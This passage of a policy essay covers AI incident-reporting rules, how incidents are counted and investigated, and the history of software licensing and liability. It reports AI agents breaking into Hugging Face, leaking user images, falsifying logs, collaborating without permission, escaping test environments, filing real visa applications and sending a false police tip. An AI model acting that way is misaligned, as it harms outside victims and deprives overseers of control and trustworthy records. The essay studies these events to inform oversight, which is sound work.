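New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The shorter deadline helps only if the law counts an event as an incident, and lawmakers brought the final text close to California's.

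The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious injury, with five days for a cybersecurity breach.

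In the United States, the AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to covering the events of June. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), two days before OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce when a model tried to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most dangerous cases on to Congress, and could impose fines of up to $2 million.

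| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on terms close to California's | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | In force; the code is voluntary |
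| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorised access, among others | 7 days | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it told the public within a day, faster than any of these rules requires, so their deadlines would have made little difference at that stage. But if a seven-day rule had covered the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the intrusion began. Officials might not have acted on it, but writing it would have made someone at OpenAI explain to an outsider why the test was still running.

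Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

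In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official from the Department of War in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). NIST, NSA and CISA then published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight. By that definition, an incident need not affect anyone outside the company, and the message board and the unauthorised internet access could have counted in May. The guidance also asks companies to notify the government.

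Hoefer describes a second case that fits the definition. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed that delay, so a reporting law also needs to require some monitoring.

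### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider a problem. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow. The incidents included both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some happened while testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

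Such a total doesn't show how often models misbehave unless we also know the number of test runs. Thirty thousand incidents in 300,000 runs would be one run in ten, while the same number in 30 million would be one in a thousand. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs "or more", and that a small percentage of these could produce the total. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce only 7,500 attempts, so tens of thousands would require several times as many runs or a higher rate. Anthropic's figure comes from tasks that a model could solve only by escaping, so it doesn't show how often models try to escape during ordinary work.

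The number of failures a company reports also depends on what it counts. A company could honestly count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, as about 700 agents that took part, or as about 17,600 automated actions, the figure given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A severity scale would distinguish between attempts that a safeguard blocked, attempts that succeeded inside a test, and attempts that reached a stranger's computer. If a company reported 10,000 blocked attempts and two intrusions one year, then 20,000 blocked attempts and no intrusions the next, its total would double even though the worst outcomes had stopped, perhaps only by luck. The federal guidance tells companies to establish severity scores but leaves a common scale for future work, and OpenAI is developing its own. If every developer uses its own scale,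 nobody will be able to compare their scores. Security products had a similar problem before the CVE list.

Smaller collections have the opposite weakness. In May 2026 METR published 44 incidents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, chosen because agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents show that several companies have the problem, but they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, relies heavily on news stories, as RISKS did, so its editors seldom learn about events inside a developer until somebody discloses them.

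Counting only what companies disclose would also make the more open ones look worse. When KQED wrote about the hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta later reported incidents of its own. The other companies may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. Even OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters, rather than OpenAI, connected the company's agents with the hijacking of a German website in May.

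### The pause, and Europe's response

OpenAI's strongest response was to stop some of its own work. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some research was slowly restarting.

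More incidents came to light in September. Mills reports that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI then announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review of past activity had been slower than it would have liked.

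The pause was expensive for OpenAI, so it carries more weight than a statement of regret. But the company decided when the pause began, what it covered and how confident it had to be to end it. The FDA, by contrast, could require AECL to get approval for its repairs to the Therac-25.

The European Commission may find out how far a public authority can go in investigating AI developers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such model testing. That argument looks stronger for the internal model that drove the attack on Hugging Face than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

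### Who should investigate, and with what

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and sets out choices for governments instead of a single design. One choice is whether a regulator should receive the reports. A regulator can compel them, but companies may tell it as little as possible for fear of punishment, which is why NASA and not the FAA collects pilots' reports. Other choices are how to combine compulsory reports above some threshold with voluntary ones below it, and what should happen after a report arrives. The last is easy to neglect, as when OpenAI's own staff in effect received a report on 27 June.

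Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argued in a 2025 paper on incidents involving AI agents that investigators need logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Without these, investigators can't tell whether the cause was the model's training, something the agent read while working, or a mistake in its reasoning. The inquiry at OpenAI supports their argument. The records gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most records also had small gaps, and agents had experimented with falsifying them. Developers should therefore keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

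METR had published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the deepest investigations, they might remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

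METR mostly got an account of what the agents did. Its agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's own analysis suggests that training had rewarded complex cheating, and that teaching agents to collaborate had led them to collaborate without permission. OpenAI is best placed to know the cause, but a cause that implicates its training methods is the one it has most reason to play down.

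CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a more permanent answer, an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. The fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that a statute should establish such an agency and give it its own staff and the power to demand evidence. The agency would also need experts and expensive computing, judging by the $400,000 that three investigators used in six days. It could start with the few cases in which an AI system has harmed someone outside the company.

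### What candour costs

The events of May and June are the best argument for reporting near misses, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered serious harm and the company still had time to prevent it. But an agency that asked for a report on every near miss might receive tens of thousands and read hardly any. It would do better to require summaries of minor near misses, including how often they happen, and full reports when an AI agent gets past a control that its developer relied on.

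Reports can also help attackers. A government file on weaknesses in AI companies' systems would be worth stealing, and a detailed account of one attack could guide the next. Computer security already has a workable compromise in coordinated disclosure. OpenAI followed it on 6 July by reporting one of the flaws to the maker of the software its agents had exploited. Claims of commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, saying the rest was intellectual property.

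Companies can share some of this privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The report found few details of how they use the agreement. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing as a subject for future work.

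Legal risk may discourage candour more than secrecy does. Hoefer points out that a frank report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. Lawmakers could bar the use of a near-miss report as evidence against the company that sent it. Courts could still obtain the underlying logs, and the protection would not cover an incident that had already harmed an outsider, just as the FAA's leniency does not cover accidents.

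However, a near miss can turn into an incident. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June under such a rule, Hugging Face could not have used that report against OpenAI after the intrusion. That would be a real loss to the victim, but the rule would protect only companies that had given warning in time.

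## Why were programmers not licensed or held liable, and should AI developers be?

A company has reason to fear a frank incident report only if someone can sue it over the incident. For most of computing's history, software makers had little to fear from lawsuits, and in most places programmers didn't need a license. By contrast, Warden points out in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* that structural engineers stamp the plans they approve and are held personally responsible if a design fault makes the building collapse. California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed about 400 people.

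Four arrangements can make engineers answer for their work. Certification is a recognised body's statement that someone is competent, but people may work without it. Licensing is a legal requirement to have a government's permission to practise, which the government can refuse or withdraw. A code of ethics describes how members of a profession should behave, but a professional society can usually do no more than expel members who break it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and a court normally decides whether someone is liable after the harm has happened.

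### Certificates and codes

Computing tried certification first. In 1962 an association of data-processing managers, soon renamed the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA), began offering an examination for a Certificate in Data Processing. Its members ran the computer departments of ordinary businesses and wanted the standing that accountants had. But employers were too short of programmers to turn away people without the certificate. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, concluded that the industry had widely ignored the DPMA's examination and others like it.

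Codes of ethics were easier to introduce than licensing because they kept nobody out. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. In the late 1990s it joined the IEEE Computer Society, the other main American society in the field, in writing a code for software engineers. The code tells engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. A structural engineer's stamp carries much the same promise, but a building usually cannot be built without the stamp, whereas most software can be sold without an engineer's approval.

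Codes of ethics may have little effect on programmers' decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants who were told to consider the ACM's code answered no differently from the rest. People may behave differently when a real job is at stake, but if a code doesn't change their answers on a questionnaire, it seems unlikely to make them defy an employer.

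### Texas and the ACM

Texas was the first American state to license software engineers. Its engineering board recognised the discipline in 1998. Because no examination existed, the board first licensed experienced applicants without one, and it asked the two computing societies to help decide what an examination should test.

The societies already had a joint committee working on a "body of knowledge", an agreed account of what software engineers should know. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, explain how the request from Texas split them. In May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing premature and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 the council withdrew from the joint committee because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. The IEEE Computer Society continued work on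 the body of knowledge alone.

The ACM had also asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had shown that separately written programs often fail together, to lead a task force on licensing and safety-critical software. Its members included an expert in certifying aircraft software, an executive from a maker of medical implants and a lawyer. The task force unanimously opposed licensing software engineers under the existing American system, which would have required them to become Professional Engineers.

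Some of their objections were to the details of that system. Candidates took an eight-hour examination in subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, and preparing for it would have left them less time to study computing. After legal challenges to the marking, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, and Knight and Leveson doubted that these could measure skill in building safety-critical software. The examiners took about three years to update a test. Most states issued licences for life, so someone who had graduated in 1970 and learned nothing since could still hold one. A company working in many states would also need engineers licensed in each one.

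Nearly all states also exempted engineers who worked for a company or the federal government. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for one or the other, so a licensing law would not have covered the people it was meant to control. This exemption explains why only about 10 percent of electrical engineers held a licence in 2001, compared with about 40 percent of civil engineers, who more often have to submit their plans to a state agency.

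A legislature could have changed all these rules, but it could not have supplied the missing knowledge. Knight and Leveson found no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and the committee writing one for software engineering in general had expressly excluded safety-critical systems. White and Simons added that the public would take a licence as an authoritative promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and that nobody knew enough to make that promise.

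### Parnas's case for licensing

David Parnas, who had introduced information hiding, held a Canadian engineering licence and thought programmers should have one too. He argued that licences protect people who cannot judge a professional's competence themselves. A patient cannot test a doctor's knowledge, but a licence shows that somebody has. The patient may not get the best doctor but is very unlikely to get an incompetent one. Governments had begun to regulate engineers after boilers exploded and bridges collapsed, and by 2002 software controlled many of the machines that engineers had once controlled with metal parts and wiring. Parnas blamed many software failures on programmers who had never heard of simple, well-accepted design principles, or who knew them but lacked the discipline to apply them.

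Parnas agreed that the profession needed a core body of knowledge but drew the opposite conclusion from the ACM's, and wanted computer scientists to help the licensing authorities decide what to test. In Canada, computer scientists and the licensing authorities had instead fought over who could use the word "engineering", after a university in Newfoundland gave that name to a computer science programme. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by then, but Parnas complained that few had trained in computer science and that many lacked knowledge he considered essential. He also pointed out that nobody had decided which projects a licensed engineer would have to control, so employers had little reason to hire one.

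### Which predictions held?

A national licensing examination for software engineers was introduced in 2013. Its developers included the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). A column in the ACM's own magazine, *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014), was still urging professional organisations to take the lead. But few engineers wanted the qualification. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering examinations, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, and only 19 registered for the one in April 2018. The council held the last sitting in April 2019.

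Warden estimates that the United States has about two million software engineers, so those 81 candidates were roughly one in 25,000. Knight and Leveson were right that engineers who did not need a licence would see little benefit in getting one, but they were too pessimistic about whether examiners could write a test. The fear of false assurance remains untested, because so few people took the examination that the public never had a chance to rely on it.

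Parnas predicted that the trouble would continue as long as anyone could call themselves a software engineer. It did, but that does not show that licences would have ended it, because the United States never tried his proposal of a strict examination and laws requiring a licensed engineer on dangerous projects. Canada is not a good test either, because its provinces restricted the title more effectively than the work, and in 2023 Alberta let people call themselves software engineers without a licence. Aviation has the best record of any industry that depends on software, and it achieved that by examining aircraft and how their makers work, without licensing programmers. This supports Knight and Leveson's view that each industry should find its own mix of inspection, standards, education and legal remedies.

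### Why software makers seldom paid

Not being licensed also protected programmers in court. A doctor who falls below the standards of the medical profession can be sued for malpractice. Knight and Leveson report that American courts consistently rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. The two worried that licensing would expose engineers to these suits and require them to pay for insurance, which cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. Jurors and insurers might then have more influence than engineers over what counted as good practice.

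Customers could still sue the company that sold the software, but its licence terms usually blocked or limited their claims. Anyone who has clicked "I agree" has probably agreed that the maker does not promise the program will work and will pay back no more than its price. In the 1990s Mortenson, an American construction company, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State still upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the program.

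A customer might try to avoid the contract by suing for negligence. American courts generally reject such claims when a defective product has cost the buyer money without injuring anyone or damaging other property. They call this the economic loss rule, which is meant to stop buyers from using negligence law to escape their contracts. If a payroll program overpays a company's staff by $200,000, the loss is purely economic. The company therefore has to rely on its contract, in which it has probably agreed to accept a refund.

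Neither barrier protects the maker much when software injures someone. For example, several victims of the Therac-25 or their families sued, and the cases ended in settlements. But most software failures waste time and money rather than injure anyone, and after most of them the maker only has to fix the bug and accept some damage to its reputation.

There are sensible arguments for this arrangement. A company that sells a $50 program cannot know whether a customer will use it for a shopping list or a $100 million bid, and a price that covered the worst case would be too high for nearly everyone else. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Many volunteers who give their programs away would stop if a bug could bankrupt them. The software industry also grew very quickly under these rules, although nobody knows how fast it would have grown under others.

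The main argument for holding software makers liable is that they can usually prevent a failure more cheaply than their customers can. Timberline knew about its bug, but Mortenson had no way to find it before losing money. Ordinary buyers cannot negotiate terms or judge which program is safer, so a careful maker may gain little by spending more on safety. Some victims have no contract with the maker at all, such as a hospital that criminals attack through other people's poorly protected machines. In 2023 the White House's cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed good practice, but Congress did not pass such a law.

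Courts do not enforce every disclaimer. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines pursue most of its claims against CrowdStrike over the faulty file of July 2024. Delta said the file had cost it about $500 million. It alleges gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and a contract often cannot waive liability for that.

### Europe's new rules and the chatbot cases

The European Union is about to remove part of the protection. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective. Makers cannot use licence terms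 to exclude this liability, and they remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce. Free software developed outside any business is exempt.

The directive still lets only individuals claim, for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, and it excludes property and data they use only for work. An employee underpaid by a payroll program would get nothing under it, and neither would a company such as Hugging Face after a break-in. A maker can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. AI developers may well rely on it, since nobody fully understands how their models work. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI systems when somebody was at fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans,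 Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

American courts are deciding case by case whether a chatbot is a product, and an older case shows why this is difficult. Two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not liable for the mistake. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be different. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software, because it is software that produces words.

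In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. Conway allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided the product liability claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied having caused his death and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms of use.

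Disclaimers still help developers in some cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong. A business that uses a chatbot to serve its customers may have less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

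### Liability for a catastrophe

Negligence law may give voluntary AI standards some legal force. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost a claim over cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one then, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo and decided that the whole trade had been careless. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals skipped the same test, and a lawyer could use a published framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

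The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a $50 million safeguard would remove a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, the right-hand side is $1 billion and the company should pay for the safeguard.

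Liability may still not give a company enough reason to add the safeguard. A company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than $1 billion, so the same 1 percent chance of disaster costs its owners only about $10 million, and they save money by leaving the safeguard out. The largest AI developers have far more to lose, but a great enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. In the worst cases, courts might no longer be able to award anything. Liability also requires somebody to trace the harm to its source, which would be hard if a model had helped one of its millions of users make a weapon.

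In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while they still had the money. Juries would have to estimate how likely each accident was to have become a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about such probabilities.

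Kierans and colleagues look to nuclear power instead. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides money to compensate victims quickly after a nuclear accident and, in return, limits the industry's liability. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers whose safety practices met its standards, and that certified developers could receive a similar limit. Limiting liability weakens the incentive to prevent harm, so the scheme would depend on the certifiers being strict. Oversight can fail even in the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a study which found that Japan's rules before the Fukushima accident encouraged officials and operators to comply on paper while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

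### What a licence for AI could cover

Testifying to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman suggested an agency that would license AI development above some level of capability and could revoke the licence. Four months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a similar licence for companies. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind. He told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Others have since proposed schemes for different parts of the industry.

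| Who or what would need approval | Who supports it | When the check would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Individual engineers | Warden, as voluntary accreditation | Before someone takes a senior job |
| Companies | Blumenthal and Hawley; Kierans and colleagues, as certification | Before and during development |
| Models | Anthropic, in its June 2026 proposal | Before release |
| Auditors | California, in the two laws Newsom signed in September 2026 | Before they examine a developer |

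The ACM's old objection to licensing individuals would apply even more strongly to AI developers. An examination needs agreed answers, and in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI much more capable than people behaves as intended. A licence would be more reasonable for narrower jobs in which good practice is better established, such as securing the computers on which developers test dangerous models.

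Warden does not think governments could keep unqualified people out of programming. He proposes accreditation, perhaps through the ACM, and a single named owner for each project who can veto decisions that affect safety. If the hacking test at OpenAI had had such an owner, the alert of 27 June would have gone to someone with clear authority to stop the test. Warden admits that executives could still dismiss the owner. He hopes that a written objection citing a recognised code of ethics would then make lawsuits against the company more likely to succeed, which would give the codes a use they have lacked so far.

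Licensing each model would work like aviation regulators' approval of aircraft, but it would come too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A company licence could cover what happens during development, including security and the monitoring of internal tests. With only about a dozen companies to supervise, a regulator could know each of them well, but it might come to depend on them for information. Strict licence conditions could also protect these companies from new competitors. A regulator might never revoke the licence of a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, because doing so would be too disruptive. It would therefore also need smaller penalties, such as ordering a single training run to stop.

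California's approach of licensing or registering auditors requires the least agreement about what a safe model is, because the state can check whether an auditor is competent and independent without settling that question. But no developer has to hire a verification organisation recognised by the state, so for now the approach has the same weakness as the software engineering examination, which no law created demand for.

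### Parnas resigns

A professional can also refuse to take part. In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The panel paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned because he believed that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, and he explained why in a series of short essays that he then published. He had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to military work.

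The system would have to recognise and track missiles whose behaviour the enemy controlled and kept secret. It would run on a network of computers that the enemy might be destroying at the same time. Nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear war. Ordinary military software becomes dependable only after people have used and corrected it, but this battle would last minutes, so programmers would have no time to fix anything. Some colleagues who shared Parnas's doubts thought the money would at least support useful research, but he considered it unprofessional to accept money for solving a problem one did not expect to solve.

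The rest of the panel continued and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that could keep operating on their own. The United States never built the full shield, so nobody found out who was right. Parnas's essays gave Congress and the public a technical argument that they could examine and that the panel had to answer, though his resignation did not stop the programme.

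### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they expected any rival that got there first to be less careful. Mills reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead; his warning was about what the pressure to race would lead to.

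Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two senior Anthropic researchers replied publicly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as agreeing with Coxon and putting his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also believed that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

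David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was closer to an engineer's. He worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour people expect at a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

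Robinson, like Parnas, argued that learning from failure was unacceptable where one failure could be a disaster. Readers can compare Robinson's account with the events at Hugging Face. Coxon's central claim is harder to check because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, and related estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgements. Parnas could also publish nearly all his reasons, whereas employees of AI companies usually have to keep technical details confidential.

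### The case for staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who led the *International AI Safety Report*, asked staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must win because its rivals would be less moral. He admits that for years he told himself comforting stories about his own research. He has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that wants to recruit such staff.

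Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, since people inside a company have far more information and resources than the public. A safety researcher who leaves may also be replaced by someone less worried. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of AI at a large charitable funder, chose to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). If companies are going to build these systems anyway, somebody has to do that work, and it matters how well they do it.

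But the same reasoning can justify almost anything that keeps a company in front. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that he still believes the company was sincere when it began and that it attracts altruistic people. But if its staff think the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, they have an altruistic reason to compromise on safety whenever caution would put it behind. He describes how the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the leaders without speeding them up, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable. Employees could guard against this drift by writing down which decisions would make them leave before each new compromise starts to look reasonable.

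People who leave an AI company can still work on AI safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he was about to join METR. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. At METR he can use what he knows about how such companies work, but when METR hires from the companies it assesses, it adds to the social ties that its critics worry about.

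None of these people could stop a model by refusing to approve it. Where the law requires an engineer's stamp, a refusal holds up the building until another licensed engineer takes responsibility for it. AI companies can replace an employee who objects without anyone outside hearing of the objection. SB 53 changes this slightly. It forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous channel for raising such concerns inside the company.
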